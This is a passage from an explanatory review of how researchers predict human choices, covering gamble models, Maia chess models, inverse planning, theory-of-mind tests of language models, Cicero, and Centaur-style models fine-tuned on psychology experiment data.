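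The difference was clearest when one gamble stochastically dominated the other, meaning that it offered at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff and a better chance of reaching some. In the laboratory, between 84% and 100% of people chose the dominant gamble in nearly all such problems. Online, the range was 62% to 97%. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers chose more randomly.

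To test this, they added two kinds of noise to the network trained on laboratory data, assuming that some people guess and that everyone else is less consistent than the laboratory participants. For the second group, they multiplied the logarithm of the predicted odds by a number below one, which moves every forecast towards 50%. The values that best fitted the online data were 27.6% guessing and a multiplier of 0.62. If the original network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble, the multiplier lowers this to 86%, and including the guessers lowers it further to 76%.

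With these two adjustments, the network's error on the choices13k test fell from 2.77 to 1.53. The researchers conclude that noise accounts for more than half of the discrepancy. But a good fit doesn't prove that 27.6% of the workers were guessing, because other differences between the groups could also push the shares towards 50%. The adjustments raised the error on the laboratory test from 0.53 to 1.43, so they describe the online participants rather than people in general.

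This affects how to interpret the earlier finding about context. The mixture of theories was trained on online workers' choices, so its estimate of how often people choose a clearly better gamble would be too low for the laboratory participants. The finding that people compare the options is better supported, because BEAST also compares them and predicted the laboratory choices well. These results are a reason to collect at least some choices from a new group before using a model with it. Estimating two noise parameters takes far less data than training a network.

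### Predicting chess moves

Chess players leave far more data than participants in gambling experiments, because websites record millions of their games. A chess engine such as Stockfish calculates what a player ought to do, much as expected value does for a gamble, but amateurs often do something else. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of neural networks trained to predict the move a human would make, including mistakes. Maia uses a network design from AlphaZero, a program that learned to win by playing itself, but Maia learns only from human games and does not search ahead for the best move.

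The players' strength is a large part of the information the models need. Chess organisations and websites measure it with ratings, which run from about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. The original Maia used a separate network for each band of ratings. Its successor, Maia-2 (2024), is a single network that receives the position and both players' ratings. In *Playing Dumb* (2026), the ratings fall into 11 categories, from below 1100 to at least 2000. For the same position, changing the rating can change the predicted move from a good one to a typical beginner's error.

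*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, the latest version of the model. It was trained on fast games played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025, sampled so that all skill levels counted equally. Maia-3 represents a rating as a blend of two learned descriptions, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5,000, rather than as a category. A rating of 1,500 is 70% the first description and 30% the second. Because nearby ratings have similar blends, the model can treat players rated 1,490 and 1,510 as nearly the same.

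Monroe and colleagues tested the models on 884,049 positions from games played in 2022. Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1% of the moves, Allie (the previous best model) 55.9%, Maia-2 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. A position often has around 30 legal moves, so random guesses would rarely be right, but some moves, such as recapturing a piece, are easy to predict. These percentages are not comparable with the 84.81% for gambles, which measures how often a model identified which of two options the majority preferred.

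Some of the improvement may come from the models' input. Maia and Maia-2 receive only the current position, while Maia-3 also receives the seven before it, which can reveal a player's plan. Even GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from 2022 that also received the game's history, scored 53.7%, higher than Maia-2. Making Maia-3 larger brought smaller and smaller gains. A version with 5 million parameters scored 55.4%, one with 23 million scored 56.6%, and the full model has 79 million.

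Maia-3's designers built in knowledge of chess, but no theory of why people blunder. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item and learns which squares are related in a given position, for example because a rook could move between them. This helped it beat Allie with less than a quarter as many parameters, so building in knowledge of the task was useful even with a huge supply of data.

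The test also excluded the moves that would probably have changed the scores most: the first ten of each game, which a model can easily memorise, and all those after a player first had less than 30 seconds left, when moves become more erratic. The result is weak evidence of how well Maia-3 would predict moves in a time scramble, or in a slow tournament game where players can think for twenty minutes.

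The score also rewards only the most likely move. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that it therefore misses the natural variability of human decisions. Like the model that predicted A for all 100 people, a program can get the best possible score by always choosing the most common move in each position.

Predicting a particular chess player's moves takes much more data than predicting those of a typical player of the same strength. According to *Matilda* (2026), fine-tuning Maia on one person's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games by that person. With about 1,000 games, the ordinary Maia was often more accurate. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reduces the number of games needed by starting from Maia-2 and training it to imitate prototype players with long records. The system then matches a new player to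 similar prototypes and adjusts from there.

Chess players have recognisable habits, and in 2021 McIlroy-Young and colleagues showed that a program could reliably identify people from a few of their games. But a game contains dozens of moves, so a slight preference across all of them can be enough to identify a player while making each move only a little easier to predict.

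## Can machines work out what others believe, want and will do next?

A model trained on thousands of gambles or millions of chess games can predict a typical choice without representing what anyone wanted or believed. In an unfamiliar situation there may be no similar choices to learn from, so a forecast has to start from the person's goals and knowledge. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people, and to predict their actions from these, theory of mind. Some researchers have written this ability into programs as an explicit calculation, while others have tested whether language models acquired it from text.

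### From actions back to goals

Route-planning software starts with a destination and works out a sensible route. Inverse planning starts with the route and asks which destinations would have made it sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

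The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the person act. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that somebody with that goal would act this way. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we multiply the two terms for every possible goal, then divide each product by the total to make the probabilities add up to one.

The same rule can cover beliefs. Nadia walks past the café on her corner and goes to another one ten minutes away. She may prefer the far café, or she may prefer the near one and think it is closed. She may also prefer the near one, think it is open and walk on anyway because she wants some air.

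| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of walking past | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the far café | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Prefers the near café, thinks it is open | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Prefers the near café, thinks it is closed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The products add up to 0.58, and dividing each by 0.58 gives the updated probability, called the posterior. (The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Nadia probably prefers the far café, but her walk also makes it more likely that she thinks the near one is closed.

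The forecast for her next walk is the average of the likelihoods, each weighted by the posterior probability of its explanation. If nothing changes, there is an 84% chance that she will go to the far café again. If a neighbour tells her that the near café is open, the third explanation no longer gives her a reason to walk past it, and the forecast drops to 72%. A model trained only on a record of her walks could not make this adjustment.

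Baker and colleagues calculate the likelihoods with a planner. Every step has a cost, the planner finds the lowest-cost route to each goal, and the logit rule turns the costs into probabilities. They tested the model by showing 16 people a dot moving through a simple maze and asking how likely it was to be heading for each of three goals. The predictions of the best version of the model, in which the dot could change its goal along the way, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings.

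A rule that used only the dot's latest move reached a correlation of 0.96, because on most paths the latest move reveals the goal. The rule and the model differed when the latest move was ambiguous but earlier ones were not. If the dot had gone around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people doubted that it was heading for a goal it could have reached faster through the gap, and the rule did not account for this. The correlations measure how well the model matches people's guesses about a dot, so they are only indirect evidence that it would be right about a person.

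The 2009 model also assumed that the dot knew the whole maze. In 2017, Baker and other researchers published an extension that infers beliefs as well as desires. Outside a small artificial world, however, nobody can list every belief and goal that a person might have. AutoToM, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, uses a language model to propose possible mental states and estimate the probabilities, then combines those probabilities with Bayes' rule.

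### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

Inverse planning needs an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. If Nadia buys a cake on every visit, a model that treats her as roughly rational will infer that she wants cake, but she may be trying to give it up and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can settle such questions without further assumptions, even if we prefer simple explanations.

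They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores actions by how much she wants to take them, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. An observer who knows the policy is looking for a pair that satisfies

p(R) = π

Every reward function R can satisfy this, because some planner ignores R and produces π. In most of science, a preference for simple explanations would rule out something so contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann construct absurd pairs that are almost as simple as any pair can be. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. In one pair, Nadia wants nothing and her planner produces π regardless. In another, she plans perfectly and wants only to do exactly what she does.

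These pairs are simple because each can be built from the simplest pair that fits Nadia, which is the one with the shortest program. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into an absurd pair, so the absurd pair is at most those few lines longer. Reversing the signs in a plausible account of Nadia also gives a simple pair. If she wanted the opposite of everything in that account, and her planner pursued the opposite of whatever she wanted, she would behave in the same way, and the program would be about as long.

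This reasoning assumes a programming language in which the extra operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the last step but do not prove it. They expect the account we would call reasonable to be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of Nadia's biases is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias.

The result limits what an observer can learn about preferences but not what they can predict, since the observer in the proof already knows everything Nadia will do. Somebody who wants to help her, or a system meant to learn human values by observing people, still needs to know whether to offer her cake or keep it out of sight. Real observers see only a small part of anyone's behaviour, so their forecasts also depend on their assumptions. For example, whether Nadia would join a group for people giving up sugar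 depends on which explanation is right.

Researchers address this problem by adding assumptions or data. In 2015, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman showed how to infer preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. That bias could explain why someone takes a detour to avoid a cake shop but buys a cake whenever she passes one. Other researchers start with a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit the data, or train a planner on tasks where they already know the person's goal.

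We could also ask Nadia what she wants, but her answer is more behaviour to interpret. It helps only if we assume that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Programmers could build the same assumptions into a machine if they knew how to state them.

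### Reasoning about other reasoners

Goals can also concern other people. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to cases where an observer has to tell whether one character is helping or hindering another's attempt to get up a hill. In a contest, each player also has to predict what the others will predict, and this chain of predictions could go on forever.

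The guessing game shows how far people reason about what others will choose. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is 33. If the others have worked that out, the best choice is 22. Another step gives 15, and the sequence continues towards 0, which is the equilibrium.

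Level-k models assume that people stop reasoning after a few steps. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, often at random. A level-1 player makes the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in experiments in 1995, the average first guess was about 37, so the winning number was about 24. A player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to one who stopped at level 2.

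Most modern versions add noise. In the invented game below, Ana chooses a row and Ben chooses a column. Each cell shows Ana's points, then Ben's.

| | Ben chooses C | Ben chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| Ana chooses B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

If Ana is at level 1, she treats Ben's choice as random, so A is worth 23.5 points to her and B 24.5. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the logit rule predicts that she will choose B 55% of the time. If she is at level 2, she also considers Ben's points. C is never worse for him than D, and the same rule predicts that a level-1 Ben will choose C 79% of the time. This makes B worth much more to Ana than A, so she chooses B 88% of the time.

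Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games of this form. Each participant played 20 different games, with a new opponent each time and no feedback in between. The researchers trained a neural network to predict directly from the points what share of people would choose each option.

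A model's completeness is its improvement over random guessing as a percentage of the network's improvement. The Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction of game theory, reached only 22%. A level-1 model with noise and a dislike of risk reached 82%. A score of 100% would mean that a model matched the network, not that it predicted perfectly.

To find out what the simpler model lacked, Zhu and colleagues let small networks adjust its settings to each game: how many steps people reason, how noisy their choices are, and how noisy they expect their opponents to be. This hybrid reached 97%, and a version that kept everyone at level 2 reached 96%. Most theories had used the same settings for every game, much as prospect theory values a gamble the same way whatever the alternative is. Changes in people's own noisiness mattered more than changes in the noisiness they expected of others.

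People chose more erratically in complex games, such as those where finding the equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning. The researchers built an index of complexity from features like this. In a second experiment with new games, people took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games that scored higher on the index, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24. All these results concern groups of people facing a game for the first time, not predictions about one particular opponent or someone who has learned from earlier rounds.

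### Playing against people

In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a program that played the board game Diplomacy with people. In the game, seven players negotiate in private, make promises they don't have to keep, and then reveal their moves at the same time. A program designed for perfectly rational players would make wrong predictions about its human allies.

Cicero therefore started with a model trained on human games, which predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation. A planning algorithm then adjusted these predictions in favour of moves with better expected results. In simplified form, the adjusted probability of a move a is

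P(a) ∝ h(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where h(a) is the probability that a typical human would make the move, Q(a) is how well it is likely to turn out, and λ sets how strongly the forecast stays with human habits. If players betray an ally 10% of the time in some position, and betrayal is better than loyalty by exactly λ, the forecast rises to about 23%. After choosing its own moves in a similar way, Cicero used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan.

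In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero's average score was more than double that of its human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) attributed its wins mainly to strategy and found it weak at persuasion and deception. Its success is therefore better evidence that AI can plan using predictions of human moves than that it can understand people through conversation.

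General-purpose language models have no separate planner of this kind. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models from 2022 and 2023 in ten-round games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players earn 8 points each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. When its partner defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It resumed cooperating when the researchers told it in the prompt that the other player might make mistakes.

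In another game, two players score only if they make the same choice. If both choose football, one gets 10 points and the other 7, and if both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. People often take turns getting their favourite. When GPT-4 played a partner that alternated, it chose its own favourite in every round and earned 50 points instead of the 85 it would have earned by taking turns.

GPT-4 had detected the pattern. When asked for predictions, it correctly forecast the partner's moves from the fifth round onwards, or from the third if the prompt described a game between two other players. But it began to take turns only when the prompt required it to predict the partner's move before each choice. In a further experiment, 195 people played against GPT-4 with or without this extra step. With it, people and the model coordinated more often, and people were more likely to think they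 were playing against a human.

Later models behave differently from GPT-4 and from one another. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large cooperated more over successive rounds, and GPT-4o tended to cooperate more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies and generations have become more alike in competition but not in cooperation. Language models' choices in these games therefore predict people's choices poorly.

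### False beliefs and mouldy crisps

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and then Anne moves it to a box. The psychologist asks a child where Sally will look for the marble. Children under about four tend to say the box, because they answer from what they themselves know.

Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 false-belief tasks. To pass a task, a model had to answer correctly about a story in which a character held a false belief, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks in 2023, about as many as six-year-old children, while models from a few months earlier passed 20%. Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such stories could make the models of the time fail. In one story, a bag of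 popcorn is labelled "chocolate". When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that a person looking at it would believe it contained chocolate.

In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas, in which somebody says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker probably didn't know, but tended not to commit to an answer.

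Predicting behaviour also requires inferring what people will do from what they know. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the crisps inside are mouldy. The researchers ask a model whether Mary knows about the mould and whether she will pay or report it. They then say that she paid and ask whether that was reasonable.

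The strongest models, including GPT-5, released in 2025, were right about the character's knowledge more than 95% of the time. But GPT-5 and most of the others lost at least 30% of that accuracy when predicting what the character would do. Only o1-preview, which reasons step by step before answering, scored above 80% on behaviour, with 84.1%. Most models did even worse at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable.

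GPT-3.5 predicted behaviour correctly only 7.6% of the time, whereas guessing would have scored 50%. It must usually have predicted what Mary would do if she knew about the problem. The high scores on the first question are also less impressive than they look, because the main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. Kosinski's tests guard against this by including stories in which the character's belief is true.

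The model failed to predict behaviour at least partly because it did not use information that it could infer. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4o's score on behaviour rose from 49.5% to 93.5% when prompts led it to consider the character's mental state before making its prediction. This resembles what happened when GPT-4 had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. A developer can add such a step, but the model then no longer has to work out for itself that the character's knowledge matters.

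### Do the tests measure theory of mind?

Psychologists credit children with theory of mind when they pass false-belief tests, and Kosinski argues that it would be inconsistent to dismiss the same answers from a machine. But an AI system, unlike a child, may have learned the usual answers from thousands of written discussions of these tests, so a test that is valid for children may not be valid for the system. Ullman concludes that failures on simple variations should count for more than a high average score, because they suggest that the system reached its correct answers by some means other than theory of mind.

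People make mistakes on trick questions too, so a single failure doesn't show that a language model can't reason about mental states. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, instead test whether GPT-4o has a consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, whether or not it resembles the human one. In the café example, suppose a language model predicts that someone who prefers the near café and thinks it is open will almost certainly stop there. If she walks past, the language model should rate it unlikely that she both prefers that café and thinks it is open, because Bayes' rule links the two answers.

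GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one, and its predictions of actions often disagreed with its inferences about mental states. Such inconsistency counts against a model mainly if people do better, and Gu and colleagues found that people were more consistent than the models on the SimpleToM questions.

Riemer and colleagues argue in a position paper that theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken", objecting that most don't test whether a model adapts to the people it deals with. By that standard, GPT-4 showed only part of the ability when it predicted that a partner would alternate, because it didn't adapt its own choices without help from the prompt.

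Which model scores higher can also depend on what a test measures. In one set of results from *OmniToM* (2026), GPT-5 did better than Mistral Large on six of seven kinds of story, but in the results for the content of beliefs, Mistral Large did better on six of the seven.

A forecaster may not need to settle this dispute when the situation is familiar. A language model trained on many descriptions of shoppers could predict that Mary will pay even if it has no general method for relating beliefs to actions. Consistency matters more when one fact changes. If the crisps are in a clear plastic tub, Mary will probably see the mould and put them back, and a useful model has to change its forecast. Tests that change one detail at a time check whether a model does this.

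Published results lag behind the latest models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even *CogToM* (2026), which compares 22 models, includes none newer than GPT-5.1. Developers have since released stronger models, which may no longer make the same mistakes.

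## Do language models trained on behavioural data predict people better?

The language models in these theory-of-mind tests learned about people from text, and most developers then train such models to give correct and helpful answers. To predict people, a model also has to reproduce their mistakes and inconsistencies. Several research groups have therefore fine-tuned language models on records of what people did in experiments and surveys.

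### How Centaur learned from experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, the best known of these models. They first built a dataset, Psych-101, by writing out data from 160 psychological experiments as text. In these experiments, 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. The tasks included gambles, memory tests, sorting objects into categories, and many in which people learn from rewards.

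Each entry contains one participant's whole session. It starts with the instructions, then records what the participant saw in each round, which key they pressed and what happened. In one experiment, participants decided whether to plant trees in two gardens. The record of a typical round shows how leafy and branchy the tree was, that the participant pressed J to reject it, and that planting it would have earned 50 points.

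Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left all of these unchanged and added a much smaller set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. This technique is called low-rank adaptation. A layer of the network normally multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers, or matrix, W. With the addition, it computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

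Training changes only L₁ and L₂, while α sets how much they affect the result. L₁ has eight columns and L₂ has eight rows, so both are far smaller than W. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W would contain about 67 million numbers, and L₁ and L₂ together would contain about 131,000.

Centaur went through the dataset once during training, which took about five days on a single graphics processor. At every choice, training adjusted the new parameters to raise the probability of the key the participant had pressed. The rest of the text served as context but did not count towards the loss, so Centaur learned to predict choices rather than instructions or payoffs.

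### New people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with Llama and with existing psychological models, each designed for a particular kind of task. Centaur predicted behaviour better than the psychological models in all but one experiment.

Binz and colleagues then tried experiments that were not in Psych-101. The first was a familiar task with a new story, in which players travelled by magic carpet instead of spaceship. The second had three options, while the most similar experiments in the training data had two. The third used logic problems based on a law school admission test, and the researchers had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training data.

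The table gives average negative log-likelihoods. The number in brackets for each score s is e^(−s), the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to what people did.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (0.64) | 0.58 (0.56) | 0.56 (0.57) |
| New story | 0.51 (0.60) | 0.63 (0.53) | 0.61 (0.54) |
| Three options | 0.42 (0.66) | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.98 (0.38) |
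| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (0.19) | 1.92 (0.15) | none |

Fine-tuning helped in every row, but the last result is still weak. Random guessing among five answers, the usual number in that exam, would score 1.61. The psychological model scored poorly with three options partly because its parameters came from a two-option experiment.

The psychological models were also at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues gave each of them one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could adjust to a person's earlier choices in the session. In two experiments, including the choices13k gambles, Centaur exceeded the estimated noise ceiling. This is possible because the usual estimate of the ceiling treats each choice separately. When Centaur predicted each choice without information about the others, it did about as well as the psychological models.

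News reports have attributed 64% accuracy to Centaur, a figure separate from these results. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives it as the model's accuracy (“up to 64%”) across a series of experiments, but it comes from a single study. Participants in that study predicted moves in four economic games, made either by people or by an artificial player. Centaur took the participants' place and predicted 64% of the human moves correctly but only 35% of the artificial ones. The original participants had also done better with human moves, so the result is evidence that Centaur resembles people in this respect. The figure's similarity to the 0.64 in the table is a coincidence.

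Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using a new, larger dataset called Psych-201, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people modestly better than its starting model, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Training language models made their predictions worse by an average of 0.11 standard deviations when the training was for following instructions, and 0.14 when it was for reasoning.

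How well such a model predicts behaviour in new tasks also depends on its size. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen models smaller than Centaur on Psych-101. For new people in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur when they added enough trainable parameters. All fourteen models predicted these choices better than the best model without behavioural training. In 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of them did, and larger models had a clear advantage. The largest had 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Centaur, so these results are compatible with Centaur's improvement on new tasks.

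### The task or the sequence of choices?

Someone who has pressed J in eight of the last ten rounds will probably press it again, and a model can use this pattern without information about what J does. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested whether Centaur does this by separating the task description from the history of choices. In some experiments, Centaur predicted better than the psychological models even without the task description. In others, it predicted worse than the psychological models once Xie and Zhu removed the history.

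Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best and altered the text in three ways. In the first test they deleted the instructions but kept the record of each round, in the second they deleted everything except the choices, and in the third they replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time. They expected a model that understood the task to drop to about chance in the first two tests and to predict J every time in the third.

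Centaur still predicted people better than the psychological models in all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and in two of the four when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues rather than understanding the instructions.

The tests with deleted or replaced instructions are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the record of the rounds still describes each tree and its payoff, which reveals much of the task. The instruction to output J also conflicts with every round in which the participant pressed a different key, and a model trained to predict participants should give more weight to what they did. The choices-only test is stronger evidence that the sequence of choices alone is informative. But Centaur predicted best with the original text in all four tasks, so it was using some of the other information.

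Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the broader research programme. The Centaur team's Psych-201 results address part of the criticism, because a model that had only memorised patterns from particular experiments should not get better at predicting behaviour in new ones. The results do not settle whether Centaur reads instructions, because it could predict choices in new experiments from habits that may be common to many tasks, such as repeating the last choice.

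Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on eight of their own models, using 27 experiments. They removed information step by step and measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained:

R = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − score with the full text)

Here k is the number of possible answers, the scores are negative log-likelihoods, and ln k is the score of a random guess. With two answers, ln k is 0.69. If removing some text raises a model's score from 0.44 to 0.48, then R is about 0.84, so the model keeps 84% of its advantage over a random guess.

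The average R was the same when they removed the instructions, which agrees with Liu and Ding's finding that instructions matter little. But R fell to −0.12, slightly worse than guessing, when they cut the instructions to a list of possible answers and replaced what participants saw and earned with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". When they kept only this list and the participants' choices, R was −0.26. These models therefore depended mainly on the content of each round.

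The models had trained on complete text, and scores below chance mean that the altered text led them to make confident errors. A model trained only on sequences of choices might predict much better, so the low scores do not show that the sequence contains little information.

Whether relying on the sequence is a fault depends on the use. A company predicting a regular customer's next order has good reason to use her previous orders. But if it wants to predict how people will respond to an offer nobody has seen before, there is no sequence to continue, so the model has to predict from the offer itself.

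### Simulating a whole experiment

A researcher who wants to try out an experiment before recruiting anyone has no human choices to put in the prompt. The model has to continue from the results of its own choices, so one unusual choice can affect all the later ones. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur this way in a task where people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree.

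*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports less success with Centaur. In a task that varied how many choices remained, Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when it made its own choices, it did not shift from exploring to choosing the best option found so far, as people do. In another task, the better option changed partway through, and in some runs Centaur never adapted. Llama predicted people's choices less accurately than Centaur in that task, but its simulated choices followed the expected pattern more closely. Predicting the next choice accurately is therefore not enough to show that a model can replace participants.

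Simulations can also mispredict people by outperforming them. Critics in a Science report (2025) pointed out that Centaur could recall more digits and react faster than people can. A psychologist using it to plan a memory test might make the test far too hard for people.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. But an accurate model can help researchers find an explanation even if it does not contain one. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model, what strategy people might be using, and it suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert.

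Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this strategy did not. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. A formula that weighed both considerations fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and, unlike Centaur, was simple enough for a psychologist to understand.

### Following one person across tasks

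Psych-101 does not link the same person's choices across experiments, so Centaur had no direct way to learn whether, for example, people who take risks with money also tend to share it. One possible remedy is to describe the person in the prompt. In their 2026 tests, Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, which hardly changed the accuracy of individual predictions.

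Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, used people's behaviour instead. They recruited 601 people in the United States and assigned most of them six tasks from a set of twelve. The tasks involved learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, judging categories and quantities, or sharing and cooperating. The published data contain 261,551 decisions by 591 people. The model receives a person's record from one task and a description of another, then predicts that person's choices in the second.

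Cross-Centaur is based on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model was first fine-tuned on Psych-101 to reproduce Centaur at a smaller scale, then trained further on the new data. When the record and the predictions came from the same reward-learning task, the further training reduced the average negative log-likelihood from 0.861 to 0.812, which means the typical probability given to the actual choice rose from 0.42 to 0.44.

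The improvement was larger when the model predicted choices about risk and delay from a different category of task. The score fell from 0.802 to 0.720, which raised the probability from 0.45 to 0.49. But Qwen3-8B without any behavioural training had scored 0.754, a probability of 0.47, so more than half of the improvement reversed a decline in performance caused by the training on Psych-101.

A model could also score better by learning about the tasks rather than the people. Asano and colleagues tested this by giving Cross-Centaur either another participant's record or no record. The table shows their results converted into probabilities.

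| Choices to predict | Own record | Another person's record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.461 | 0.450 | 0.445 |
| Risk and delay | 0.454 | 0.424 | 0.411 |
| Categories and quantities | 0.458 | 0.456 | 0.447 |
| Sharing and cooperating | 0.345 | 0.327 | 0.325 |

In every category, the model predicted people better with their own record from another task than with somebody else's, by between 0.3 and 3 percentage points. What people do in one task therefore helps to predict what they will do in another, but only slightly. The effect may be small because the model also receives the person's earlier choices in the second task, which may soon reveal much of the same information. Somebody else's record was also better than none, so comparing a person's own record with no record would overstate how much information about that particular person helps.

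In a harder test, Asano and colleagues excluded the task being predicted from the new training data. Cross-Centaur beat their version of Centaur in nine of the twelve tasks, mostly by very small margins. It also underestimated how much people's success varied on one of the reward-learning tasks.

### Surveys, personal writing and synthetic respondents

Laboratory tasks cover only a small part of what people do. Be.FM, a model from 2025, therefore adds surveys and behavioural science literature to experimental data. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, also use essays and social media posts to train their model, Chiron. They started from the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and trained it on three objectives at once, by minimising

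L = L_pred + 8·L_meas + L_pop

The first term, L_pred, is the negative log-likelihood of a person's answers that Ye and colleagues left out of the prompt. For example, the model might receive someone's views on family and work and have to predict their view on cheating on taxes. The second, L_meas, is the squared error in estimates of up to 109 psychological characteristics, such as anxiety or extraversion. Chiron calculates these estimates directly from the network's internal numbers instead of writing a score as text. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's questionnaire scores, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the general-purpose language models.

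The third term, L_pop, trains Chiron to reproduce the spread of answers in a group. Published experiments rarely include each participant's answers, so Ye and colleagues created synthetic respondents. They took answers from several language models and changed as few as possible to make the averages, standard deviations and treatment effects match the published ones. If the published answers varied widely around 4 on a seven-point scale and the language models' answers were nearly all 4s, the procedure would change some of the 4s to 2s and 6s. Synthetic respondents in the same condition share a prompt but give different answers, so Chiron learns to spread its predictions instead of repeating the most likely answer.

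Chiron predicted individuals' answers across 29 areas of behaviour with an average accuracy of 0.504, while GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 0.393 and 0.418. But Chiron had trained on other people's answers in most of these areas, so part of its lead may come from having learned which answers are common. Comparing Chiron with a baseline that always predicts the most common answer would show how large that part is.

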